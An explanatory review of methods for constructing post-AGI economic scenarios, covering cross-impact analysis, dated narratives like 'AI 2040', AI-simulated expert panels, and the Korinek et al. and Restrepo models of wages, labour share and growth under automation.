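Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, explains the method, which he developed in 2001. Experts score how strongly each state of one variable promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. To test a combination, the analyst adds up the scores that each state receives from the states of all the other variables. The combination is consistent if no variable has an alternative state with a higher total. In symbols, for every variable j and every alternative state l:

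Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

Here zᵢ is the state of variable i in the combination, and Cᵢⱼ is the table of scores for the effect of variable i on variable j.

The example below has three variables with two states each. The automation share is high if AI does most of its tasks outright and low if it mostly helps workers. Ownership of AI capital is concentrated or broad, and income support is strong or weak. **The scores are invented for illustration.** Each row shows how one state affects the states in the columns.

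| | Automation high | Automation low | Ownership concentrated | Ownership broad | Support strong | Support weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Automation high** | | | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| **Automation low** | | | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| **Ownership concentrated** | +2 | −2 | | | −2 | +2 |
| **Ownership broad** | 0 | 0 | | | +1 | −1 |
| **Support strong** | +1 | −1 | −3 | +3 | | |
| **Support weak** | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | | |

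The scores are based on the assumption that high automation sends more income to whoever owns the AI and makes voters want more support. When a few people own most of the AI, they resist paying for that support. Strong support gives households money to invest, which spreads ownership, and it makes workers less likely to fight automation.

Take high automation, concentrated ownership and weak support. Strong support would score +1 from high automation and −2 from concentrated ownership, a total of −1. Weak support scores +1, so it stays. High automation scores 2 − 1 = +1 and concentrated ownership scores 2 + 1 = +3, both higher than their alternatives, so the combination is consistent. The same check on all eight combinations gives:

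| Automation | Ownership | Support | What the scores favour instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Concentrated | Weak | Nothing: **consistent** |
| High | Broad | Strong | Nothing: **consistent** |
| Low | Broad | Weak | Nothing: **consistent** |
| High | Concentrated | Strong | Broad ownership, weak support |
| High | Broad | Weak | Low automation, concentrated ownership, strong support |
| Low | Concentrated | Strong | High automation, broad ownership, weak support |
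| Low | Concentrated | Weak | High automation, broad ownership |
| Low | Broad | Strong | High automation, weak support |

High automation can therefore last with broad ownership and strong income support, or with concentrated ownership and weak support. Suppose a society starts with high automation, concentrated ownership and strong support. It settles into the first combination if ownership spreads before the owners can get support cut, and into the second if the cuts come first. Weimer-Jehle describes several rules for the order in which variables adjust. The choice of rule doesn't change which combinations are consistent, but it can change which one a given starting point leads to.

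The result can depend on a single score. If strong support added only 1 to broad ownership instead of 3 (and took only 1 from concentrated ownership), the combination of high automation, broad ownership and strong support would no longer be consistent. An optimist and a pessimist who disagreed about that one effect would publish different sets of scenarios. The method makes such a disagreement easy to find but can't resolve it.

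The method can also show what experienced scenario writers have missed. *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (Schweizer and Kriegler, 2012) applied it to the emissions scenarios that the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, published in 2000. The four main storylines varied widely in consistency, and the set underrepresented futures with very carbon-intensive development. These results depend on the scores entered in the table.

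The method has two limits that matter for a post-AGI scenario. It scores variables in pairs, so it is poorly suited to effects that depend on three variables at once. It also identifies only combinations in which a society might settle. If AI keeps changing quickly, a society could spend decades in combinations that the method rules out.

### Dated narratives and backcasting

A dated narrative describes a single chain of events year by year, and each event has to follow from the ones before it. Sarma and colleagues report that supporters think this makes critics say which step they find implausible, while sceptics reply that plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. Arithmetic supports the sceptics, since a story with twenty steps, each 95 percent likely given the ones before it, has a 36 percent chance of happening.

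In backcasting, the author describes a desired future and works back to the present, asking at each step what would have to be in place just before. Suppose the goal is for every household to get a third of its income from shares in AI companies by 2050. A public fund might have to hold those shares by the 2040s. To afford them, it might have to buy before their price rises, which could require a law within a few years. Backcasting can show how soon a step like this law would be needed, but not whether anyone will take it in time.

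The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, built its dated narrative *AI 2040: Plan A* around a recommendation. In the story, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They delay it from 2030 to 2040, make AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), who published the scenario in July, describe it as what should happen, not what will, but they present the effects of the deal as predictions. The scenario could therefore be refuted by objections that the deal wouldn't prevent secret AI projects, but not by objections that it wouldn't happen.

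The group calls its reason for writing in this form "scenario scrutiny". It thinks most AI policy proposals look worse once somebody tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. On enforcement, for example, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes chip makers selling only to licensed customers, under inspection by both countries, and reports an estimate that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. A reader can dispute a figure like that more easily than a general call for international cooperation.

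The economics are more extreme than in the other two sets. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, the scenario has growth of 50 percent in 2032, and critics dispute its assumptions about automated research and the speed of diffusion. In the scenario, world output grows about 200-fold over the 2030s, or roughly 70 percent a year. Average wealth rises about as much because the population hardly grows, and a "Citizen's Dividend" distributes the gains.

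| Set | Method | What it fixes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Two-axis matrix | Pace of AI progress and workers' skills in 2030 | Ownership as a separate variable; an economy that runs on AGI |
| CFG | Morphological analysis, then dated narratives | Answers to nine yes-or-no questions, mostly about AI development and geopolitics | Job loss and AI uptake as inputs; probabilities |
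| *AI 2040* | Dated narrative of a recommended policy | A US–China deal in 2029 that mostly works | Failure to agree, except in alternative plans |

All three sets start before AGI is in wide use, so much of their content is about the transition. Even in the World Economic Forum's fastest scenario, AGI has not yet arrived by 2030. *AI 2040* is the most useful for writing a post-AGI scenario, because it follows a heavily automated economy for about a decade.

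### Can AI models stand in for the experts?

Filling in a large cross-impact table takes a lot of expert time, since fifteen variables with three states each need 1,890 scores. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for this work in a study of Germany's energy transition to 2050. The model simulated five experts, on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. Ross and Ross instructed them to argue and not to agree too quickly, but to settle on one answer for each item and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

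Ross and Ross then simulated 10,000 paths from 2025 to 2050. They varied the scores at random, with larger changes where the panel was less confident. Ten simulated stakeholders chose one path from a shortlist of four, and three more simulated experts turned it into figures for energy models. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, so anyone can look up the reason for a particular score.

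The chosen path ends close to net-zero emissions, but Ross and Ross had told the stakeholders to prefer such paths. They also don't compare the panel's scores with human experts' scores. The 10,000 runs can't make up for this, because they start from the model's answers and vary the scores by amounts based on its own confidence.

A panel is useful partly because its members make different mistakes. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), researchers had one model judge whether evidence supported a claim in three roles, as a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert. The correlations between the roles' errors ranged from 0.52 to 0.86 in the pooled data. Averaging five panellists with errors this correlated reduces error roughly as much as averaging 1.1 to 1.6 independent ones.

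Asking for more varied characters may not be enough. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) documents "persona collapse", in which a simulated population varies less than the people it represents. Training models to play personas didn't fix it. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) ran 60 discussions among personas based on groups of real survey answers. The personas started further apart than human participants usually do, but discussion didn't bring their preferences closer together, whereas it does for people.

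Lorenz and Fritz (2026) argue in *Scalable Delphi* that to be reliable on questions nobody can answer, a panel must do well on similar questions with known answers and must improve when given relevant evidence. They had simulated panels estimate how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. Panels run on two leading models were off by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and tests, most of the accuracy disappeared, as it should. But the panellists' ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80 percent of the time, and the panels differed most from human experts on long-term questions and open-ended counts.

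Post-AGI scenarios consist largely of long-term questions, few of which resemble questions with known answers. Agreement with human experts would help, but it would have to cover the size of effects as well as their direction. In the invented example above, a change from 3 to 1 eliminated a scenario even though the direction stayed the same. In *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), Google's Gemini matched the direction of sleep experts' ratings on 95 percent of items, though it lacked their practical experience.

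Before relying on a simulated panel, researchers should at least have human experts score part of the same table, repeat the exercise with models from several companies, and check whether the same combinations remain. Until then, such a panel is an inexpensive way to draft a table for people to correct.

### Middle scenarios, vivid detail and unchanged institutions

When a set has a slow, a medium and a fast scenario, readers tend to take the medium one as the forecast, even if the authors give no probabilities. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios for 2030 could be read this way. Choosing scenarios that differ in kind helps prevent this, as with the three consistent combinations in the cross-impact example, which have no natural middle.

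Scenarios still reflect judgments about likelihood when their writers decline to assign probabilities. CFG decided not to assign any, but it had already removed combinations it found implausible, and in its summary it calls non-disruptive AI scenarios "unlikely".

Vivid detail can make a scenario seem more likely while making it less probable. In one ending of CFG's *Plateau* scenario, AI stocks fall sharply after a chief executive makes an offhand remark about an "AI winter". The remark makes the crash easier to picture, but a crash triggered by a remark can't be more probable than a crash in general.

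Authors also tend to change the technology but leave governments, companies and courts much as they are. In a reader comment on the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Csaba Tóth asked why the US government doesn't take over the AI companies in *AI 2040*. He argued that politicians would hardly leave superintelligence in private hands if they believed it was close and dangerous. CFG is better at showing institutions adapt in the other ending of *Plateau*, where a wave of AI-assisted hacking leads the EU to turn its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers.

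The cross-impact example has the same weakness, because it assumes that the state can still tax AI owners and that voters can still make it do so. An author could add a variable for whether elections still decide policy. This would double the combinations from 8 to 16 and the scores from 24 to 48, and some of the new scores would be very hard to justify from experience.

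## Calculating a scenario to 2030

A cross-impact table can show that automation lowers the labour share, but calculating by how much takes a model with equations and numbers. Korinek and colleagues published their full model in September 2026, so readers can trace how a few assumptions about AI produce figures for GDP, wages and unemployment in 2030. The model covers the transition to pervasive AI use, and even in its most extreme scenario, AI does only 30 percent of the economy's work by 2030.

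The publisher, the Anthropic Institute, is part of a company that sells AI, and some of the model's starting values come from records of how people use that company's product. Outside economists commented on a draft. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page where readers can run the model on their own assumptions, lists the criticisms still open. Some reviewers thought the most extreme scenario was really a thought experiment, while others thought the mildest one understated what the data already show. Charles Jones, one of the paper's five authors, argues elsewhere that AI will add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

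### Tasks and the cheaper way to do them

Korinek and colleagues treat the economy as a long list of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. Workers perform each task many times, and AI arrives one performance at a time, so some contracts get an AI review while others don't. Total output Y combines the output yᵢ of every performance:

Y = ( Σᵢ ωᵢ^(1/σ) × yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1))

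The weight ωᵢ is the performance's share of spending before AI, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Korinek and colleagues set σ to 0.5, which makes tasks complements, so a large increase in contract reviews adds little to output if the other tasks don't expand.

Either labour or capital can do each performance:

yᵢ = A × aLᵢ × ℓᵢ + aKᵢ × kᵢ

Here ℓᵢ and kᵢ are the labour and capital used, aLᵢ and aKᵢ measure how good each is at the task, and A is the stock of ideas, which makes workers more productive at everything. Since the two inputs simply add up, a firm has no reason to mix them and picks whichever is cheaper. If w is the wage and r is the price of renting capital for a year, the cost of one unit is

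cᵢ = the smaller of w / (A × aLᵢ) and r / aKᵢ

Suppose a lawyer's review of a contract costs $100 and an AI system can do it for $64. The firm switches to AI, and the $64 goes to whoever owns the system. If AI instead helps the lawyer work faster, the review may also cost $64, but the money is still wages. Productivity rises by the same amount in both cases. Korinek and colleagues assume that the technology determines which one happens, so firms in the model can't choose to keep the lawyer.

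In this scenario, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62.4 percent of workers. Other workers, such as electricians and cooks, do their jobs without it.

### From three numbers to GDP

The size of the AI shock depends on the share of all tasks that AI affects (m), diffusion across those tasks (d) and the productivity gain each time AI does one (a). The gain is expressed as a natural logarithm, so 0.30 means 35 percent more output, 0.45 means 57 percent more, and 0.80 means more than twice as much. Two further assumptions, the automation share (ψ) and the number of new tasks for people per task AI automates (ρ), affect who benefits.

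| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected, m | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Diffusion, d | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per task, a | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| **m × d × a** | **0.012** | **0.054** | **0.24** |
| Automation share, ψ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New tasks per automated task, ρ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

Each of the first three assumptions is at most three times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but their product is twenty times as large. Someone who is a little more optimistic about all three of capability, adoption and usefulness will therefore project a very different economy.

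The product overstates the gain for the whole economy, because m weights tasks by their share of wages, and wages are 60 percent of income. Multiplying by 0.6 gives the approximate rise in total factor productivity (TFP), the extra output an economy gets from the same labour and capital. In the substantial scenario that is 0.6 × 0.054 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. The exact solutions for the three scenarios are 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent.

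GDP rises by more than this because automation also calls for more capital. When AI takes over a task, the whole wage bill for that task moves to capital, however small the saving. Korinek and colleagues approximate the change in the labour share (in logarithms) as

change in labour share ≈ −(1 − ρ)ψmd + (1 − σ)ψmda − (1 − σ) × (0.4/0.6) × change in r

In the substantial scenario, the wage bills that move to capital, minus those that new tasks bring back to labour, contribute −0.0675. Automated tasks become cheaper and take up a smaller share of spending, which adds 0.020. But all firms demand more capital, so its rental price rises by about 4.5 percent, which subtracts 0.015. The total is −0.062, which would lower the labour share from 60 to 56.4 percent, compared with 56.1 percent in the full model.

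The rising rental price also brings in more capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the price increases the capital stock by about 3 percent, so a 4.5 percent rise adds roughly 14 percent. In standard growth accounting, the GDP gain is the rise in TFP, plus the rise in capital times capital's share of income, minus the fall in employment times labour's share. The table below applies this formula to the model's results, using the average of each share's starting and final values. Contributions are in log points, which add up and are close to percentages when they are small.

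| Contribution to GDP in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 0.7 | 3.1 | 12.6 |
| Added capital | 0.9 | 5.4 | 21.2 |
| Fewer people in work | −0.1 | −0.5 | −4.6 |
| Total, converted to percent | 1.6 | 8.3 | 34 |
| **GDP gain in the full model, percent** | **1.6** | **8.3** | **32.4** |

The match is slightly worse in the extreme scenario, where the shares move so far that averaging them gives only a rough approximation. In all three scenarios, more than half of the gain comes from added capital. Korinek and colleagues also give a shortcut formula for output, but it assumes that every displaced worker has already settled into a new job. It gives gains of about 9 percent in the substantial scenario and 41 percent in the extreme one, so slow job-switching reduces output considerably in the extreme scenario.

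### Losing a job and finding another

As AI takes over cognitive tasks, firms need fewer people to do them. Firms would keep everyone on if cognitive wages immediately fell far enough, but Korinek and colleagues assume that wages close only half of the gap to that level each year. While wages remain above it, firms stop replacing people who quit, and they lay off others if that isn't enough.

Unemployed workers can look for jobs in both groups of occupations, but they are at a disadvantage outside their own. In normal times, 100 unemployed cognitive workers count as only 17 searchers in the market for jobs in the other group. This figure is based on survey data in which about one in seven people who find a job switches groups. Korinek and colleagues lower the number to 8 in the substantial scenario and 4 in the extreme one. They reason that managers and professionals rarely switch groups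 even now, and that switching gets harder when many people try it at once.

The number of people hired each month in each group depends on effective searchers (S) and job openings (v):

hires = 0.76 × S × v / (S^1.27 + v^1.27)^(1/1.27)

Hiring depends on both openings and suitable applicants, so adding more of one does little when the other is scarce. Each month, employers in the growing occupations advertise only some of the jobs they need to fill: 10 percent in the modest scenario, 25 percent in the substantial one and 50 percent in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, the faster advertising partly offsets the harsher treatment of job-switchers.

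In the extreme results, cognitive occupations lose about 13 jobs by 2030 for every 100 people in the labour force, and other occupations add about 5. That leaves about 8 more people unemployed, in addition to the 4 who would have been unemployed anyway, so the unemployment rate is about 12 percent.

### The extreme scenario

In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the year to January 2030 and ends 32 percent above its path without AI. For comparison, US growth during the dot-com boom peaked at 4.7 percent in 1999. The labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent. Wages in cognitive occupations end 11.5 percent below their path without AI, which is slightly below their mid-2026 level. Wages in other occupations end 34 percent above their path without AI. Cognitive employment falls by more than a fifth, and 17.9 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed.

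Other workers' wages rise because tasks are complements. On its web page, Anthropic gives the example of AI speeding up designs and permits, so that more construction projects start and demand for builders rises. Few cognitive workers become builders in time to meet this demand, so existing builders can charge more.

The average wage of people with jobs rises by 9.7 percent, but employment is about 8 percent lower, so total labour income is just 0.5 percent above its no-AI path. Nearly all the extra GDP therefore goes to owners of capital, whose income rises by 81 percent.

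The cognitive workforce as a whole earns 31 percent less than it would have without AI. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a government could make up this loss by paying cognitive workers about 9 percent of GDP, close to the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare. Everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off. They add that no transfer on this scale has ever followed a technological change.

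Growth of 15 percent a year would double the economy every four and a half years, but in this model it couldn't last long. The growth comes from AI's share of work rising from 1.4 percent to 30 percent in three and a half years. That share can't exceed 62.4 percent, because people do all the physical work. Growth would slow sharply as AI approached the limit, unless the gain per task kept rising fast.

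The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas object to predictions of double-digit growth over the next decade. *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reports their point that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would take growth of 16.6 percent every year. The extreme scenario reaches nearly that rate, but only at the end. Moll also doubts that AI will spread as fast as such growth requires, and this doubt does apply to the extreme scenario.

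Other models give figures of a similar size. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, world output still grows by 12 percent a year once AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, even in simulations that allow for cautious investors and slow job-switching. The extreme scenario has faster growth with only 27 percent of tasks automated. The two results are compatible because growth depends on how quickly automation advances as well as how far it has gone.

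### How fast can the economy add capital?

Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about how easily capital expands. A supply elasticity of 1 means that a 1 percent rise in the rental price increases the capital stock by 1 percent. With unlimited supply, firms can get as much capital as they want at the old price.

| Extreme scenario in 2030 | Elasticity 1 | 3 (main case) | 6 | Unlimited |
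|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Labour share | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |
| Net return on capital | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |

The wage result even changes sign. The paper's equations explain why:

change in wage ≈ mda − (0.4/0.6) × change in r

If capital stays as cheap as before, workers get the whole productivity gain. Every 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital lowers their wages by two thirds of a percent. When capital is scarce, the machines that take over workers' tasks also use buildings, equipment and computing power that workers need. In the substantial scenario, the average wage is 5.6 percent above its no-AI path with unlimited capital, but 1.6 percent below it with an elasticity of 1.

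The main case assumes a very large building programme. Capital in the model is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so a stock 56 percent larger means extra capital worth about two years of GDP. The economy would have to build nearly all of it between mid-2026 and 2030, spending more than half of GDP every year on top of ordinary investment. Even the substantial scenario requires extra capital worth about half a year of GDP, or roughly 14 percent of GDP annually.

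Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that an elasticity of 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because automated cognitive work relies heavily on computing equipment, which companies can finance on world markets and build in a year or two. They don't model households' saving decisions, and they say linking the return on capital to growth could raise that return substantially. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, so they would want a higher return before lending. These limits on saving make the column for an elasticity of 1 look more realistic for the extreme scenario than the main case, and the average wage falls in that column.

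Korinek and colleagues describe a worse case for workers, in which AI spreads widely, replaces people and creates no new tasks, but improves each task only as much as in the substantial scenario. With a capital elasticity of 1, GDP is 7.2 percent higher in 2030, but total labour income falls by 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the GDP gain. The extreme scenario has more unemployment but leaves far more money for compensation, so a society could find the less capable AI harder to deal with.

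### How quickly do wages fall?

They also varied how fast cognitive wages adjust.

| Extreme scenario in 2030 | Fully flexible wages | Main case | Very rigid wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | −42.2% | −11.5% | +2.8% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +70.1% | +33.6% | +21.1% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.6% | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.1% | 11.9% | 15.2% |
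| GDP, compared with no AI | +36.6% | +32.4% | +29.2% |

With flexible wages, nearly everyone keeps a job, but cognitive pay falls by more than two fifths. With very rigid wages, almost a quarter of cognitive workers are unemployed, while those who keep their jobs earn slightly more than they would have without AI. GDP changes much less than pay or unemployment. The headline figure of "nearly one in five unemployed" therefore depends heavily on a guess about how wages are set, and low unemployment in 2030 wouldn't prove that AI had left cognitive workers unharmed.

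The evidence for that guess is mixed. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, which suggests that wages adjust slowly, but the pay of new hires follows productivity closely. Korinek and colleagues chose a value in between.

### Measured and assumed numbers

The figures for the labour market before AI come mostly from official surveys, but nearly all the numbers that make the scenarios differ are assumptions.

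| Parameter | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in cognitive occupations | 62.4% | Measured |
| Unemployment in normal times | 3.8% | Measured |
| Unemployed people who find a job each month | 22% | Measured |
| Tasks affected, mid-2026 | 14% | Measured from Claude use, as a proxy for all AI |
| Diffusion, mid-2026 | 10% | Judgment, starting from a Census survey of firms |
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.5 | Published estimates, which disagree |
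| Elasticity of capital supply | 3 | Half of a published long-run value |
| Speed of wage adjustment | Gap halves each year | Judgment, from mixed evidence |
| Tasks affected, diffusion and gain per task in 2030 | Varies by scenario | Assumed |
| Automation share | 50, 75 or 90% | Assumed; the lowest value resembles current chat use |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5, 0.25 or 0 | Assumed; the highest value resembles recent history |
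| Difficulty of changing occupation | Varies by scenario | Measured for the modest scenario, assumed for the others |
| Speed of advertising new jobs | 10, 25 or 50% of the shortfall a month | Assumed |

Measured starting points don't restrict the results much. All three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 measurements and diverge almost entirely after 2027. The share of work that AI does then has to grow about threefold by 2030 in the modest scenario, more than eightfold in the substantial one and more than twentyfold in the extreme one. The paper's survey of 10,980 US adults gives median results close to the substantial scenario, which shows that the public finds these assumptions plausible but doesn't test whether they are correct.

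Since m and d always appear multiplied together, the model can give the same results for highly capable AI that few firms use as for limited AI that many firms use. If AI could do 60 percent of tasks with 20 percent diffusion, the results for 2030 would be the same as in the substantial scenario. The two economies might develop very differently afterwards, because only the one with 20 percent diffusion would have a lot of unused capability.

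The assumption that people get no new tasks accounts for about two thirds of the fall in the labour share in the extreme scenario. The exact solution for an economy without unemployment gives a labour share of about 45 percent in that scenario, close to the full model's result. The same formula would give about 55 percent if AI created one new task for every two it automated, as in the modest scenario.

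*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds a similar pattern with a different model. In that model, the labour share settles at about 40 percent if no new tasks appear and about 60 percent if new tasks fully offset automation.

Raising the elasticity of substitution between tasks from 0.5 to 1 in the extreme scenario lowers the labour share in 2030 by only about one percentage point. With the lower elasticity, people spend a smaller share of income on the tasks AI makes cheap, but a larger share on everything that uses capital, which is now more expensive. These two effects nearly cancel out.

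The elasticity matters more for employment if AI mostly assists workers. At 0.5, firms need fewer people as tasks get cheaper, but above 1 the same occupations could grow. Some of Anthropic's reviewers questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all, and the answer is largely built into the model's assumptions.

### What would the missing forces change?

Korinek and colleagues say they leave out several forces, including feedback from AI research, which would probably push growth up. They assume that research spending follows GDP, so even in the extreme scenario it is only about a third higher in 2030. New ideas also get harder to find and take years to accumulate. As a result, AI raises the stock of ideas by 0.6 percent by 2030.

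AI's effect on AI research could be much larger. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes how AI can speed up this research by doing a growing share of the tasks and by getting more research out of each unit of computing power. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and automates 5 percent of work in other sectors, and finds that growth becomes explosive within six years. Korinek co-wrote both papers, so he doesn't think the omitted effect is negligible.

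But adding this feedback to the extreme scenario would count some of it twice. Korinek and colleagues write that the gains from self-improving AI are in effect "hard-coded" into the productivity gain per task, and Anthropic says the extreme scenario would likely require such AI. Leaving the feedback out matters more for the other scenarios, because it could turn a substantial scenario into an extreme one after 2030, or before.

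Politics would more often slow AI adoption. Axios mentions opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI development, either of which would reduce the share of work AI does and so lower both GDP and job losses. Governments could also subsidise adoption, or tax the gains and pay displaced workers. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact…* (2026), says very fast growth would give policymakers options "unimaginable today". Payments to displaced workers would raise household incomes without changing the model's wage figures. But if governments funded them by taxing capital, investment might fall, which would push wages down.

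A shortage of demand would lower output and raise unemployment. Korinek and colleagues calculate GDP from what the economy can produce and assume that somebody buys it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models what happens when displaced workers spend less. If a worker who earned $50,000 recovers half of it through a new job or benefits, the industry loses up to $25,000 of demand. Owners gain some of the money, but they spend a smaller share of it on the industry's products than workers would. Lower sales can then lead to layoffs in firms that don't use AI.

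How much this would matter in the extreme scenario depends on investment. Total labour income is about the same as without AI, and a building programme worth half of GDP each year would create enormous demand for construction, chips and power. While the programme lasted, inflation and high interest rates would be more likely problems than unsold goods. If it stopped suddenly, perhaps because AI companies couldn't repay their loans, the economy would lose that demand just as many people were out of work. A financial crisis would also make capital harder to get, and that is when average wages fall.

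Korinek and colleagues also understate the cost of changing jobs. In their scenario, a displaced manager who becomes an electrician immediately earns what other electricians earn, but displaced workers who change occupation usually take a substantial pay cut.

Of the things the scenario leaves out, robotics would change the results for workers most. Robots would raise GDP further, because physical work would no longer limit growth in the rest of the economy. They would also take over some of the jobs that displaced cognitive workers move into, and remove the scarcity that raises other wages by 34 percent. In an earlier model by Korinek and Suh, in which machines take over all work within 20 years, growth reaches about 18 percent a year and wages fall by about 85 percent, according to *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025).

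## Calculating the long run, when AI can do all the work

Korinek and colleagues end their analysis in 2030, when people still do most of the economy's work. To study what happens once AI can do all of it, economists usually leave out the details of hiring and job-switching and ask where the economy ends up. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), a chapter in the NBER volume on transformative AI, does this with very few assumptions. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

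### Restrepo's premise

Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of valuable work if it has enough computing power, or compute, and that total compute keeps growing without limit. Physical work is included, since computers can control machines. Replacing a person takes a finite amount of compute in every job, but some jobs may require so much that nobody automates them.

The premise is most debatable for jobs like therapy, where people may want a human being. Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. He imagines a system that matches the world's best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks who would still insist on a human. In his model, jobs that benefit from a human touch take a lot of compute to automate, but they can all be automated.

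He then divides work into *bottleneck* and *supplementary* work. Output can't keep growing unless bottleneck work grows too or becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy grows, without its price rising indefinitely. He suggests the arts, hospitality, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics as examples.

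The number of people doesn't grow with the amount of compute, so any bottleneck work left entirely to people would eventually hold back everything else. Using compute for that work would then be worthwhile. AI therefore ends up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may still do some supplementary work without AI.

Restrepo argues that this is consistent with comparative advantage, the principle people often cite to claim that humans will always have something to specialise in, because the principle doesn't require both sides to specialise. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce everything and set the prices. If AI is like the large country, people can still work, but AI does the same work alongside them.

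### Why output becomes linear in compute

A small example with invented numbers shows how the model works. An economy has 100 workers and produces only reports. Each report must be written and checked, and either job takes a worker one day. AI needs 4 units of compute to write a report in a day and 10 units to check one.

Without AI, 50 of the 100 workers write and 50 check, so they produce 50 reports a day and each earns half a report. Suppose AI then learns to write but not to check. With plenty of compute, all 100 workers can check, and output doubles to 100 reports a day. More compute would not raise output further, so compute earns nothing and the workers receive all the output, one report each.

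Once AI can also check, it can produce a whole report with 14 units of compute, so each extra unit adds 1/14 of a report. A worker who checks saves 10 units, while one who writes saves only 4, so all the workers check. Each of them adds 10/14, or 0.71, of a report. No employer will pay a worker more than that, because the compute to replace the worker costs the same amount.

In Restrepo's notation, when all work is a bottleneck,

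Y = A × (Q + Σₛ CEU(s) × H(s))

W(s) = A × CEU(s)

Q is the amount of compute, A is the output from one more unit of it, and H(s) is the number of people with skill s. CEU(s), the "compute-equivalent units" of a skill, is the compute needed to replace one person with that skill in the most compute-intensive task they do. In the example, A is 1/14 and CEU is 10.

| What AI can do | Compute | Reports a day | Wage | Labour share |
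|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Write | 1,800 | 100 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Write and check | 1,800 | 200 | 0.71 | 36% |
| Write and check | 13,000 | 1,000 | 0.71 | 7% |
| Write and check | 139,000 | 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.7% |

Output is linear in the last three rows because people and compute now do the same work, so their contributions add up, whereas production in the earlier rows required both. The wage stops falling and stays at 0.71 however rich the economy becomes, so the labour share tends to zero.

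Supplementary work doesn't change this. If people kept a job such as hosting guests, their wage could rise only until automating the job became worthwhile. Wages could keep growing only if there were some work that no amount of compute could replace, perhaps because customers value that a person did it. Restrepo assumes there is no such work, so a reader who finds his therapist example unconvincing has good reason to doubt his conclusion about wages.

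The labour share could take a long time to approach zero. Restrepo estimates that the human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. If replacing a person takes as much compute as a brain, 8 billion people are equivalent to at least 80,000 times today's compute. For people's share of the combined total to fall to 1 percent, compute would have to double 23 to 30 times. That would take 60 to 80 years at the average pace of 1980 to 2007, or 23 to 30 years if compute doubled annually. More efficient AI would shorten this, since every thousandfold reduction in the compute needed to replace a person removes about ten doublings.

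### Better off than whom?

Restrepo also proves that total wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as before AGI. If they weren't, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce as people used to, and earn more there. In the example, workers earn 0.71 with AGI, compared with 0.50 without any AI.

But they earned 1.00 when checking was the only job AI couldn't do. The proof starts from an economy with no compute, so it doesn't guarantee that wages stay above today's. It also applies only to total wages, so some groups may lose. And it assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land and energy were scarce too, a zone without AGI would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. Restrepo expects this to matter little, because AGI would help expand the supply of both.

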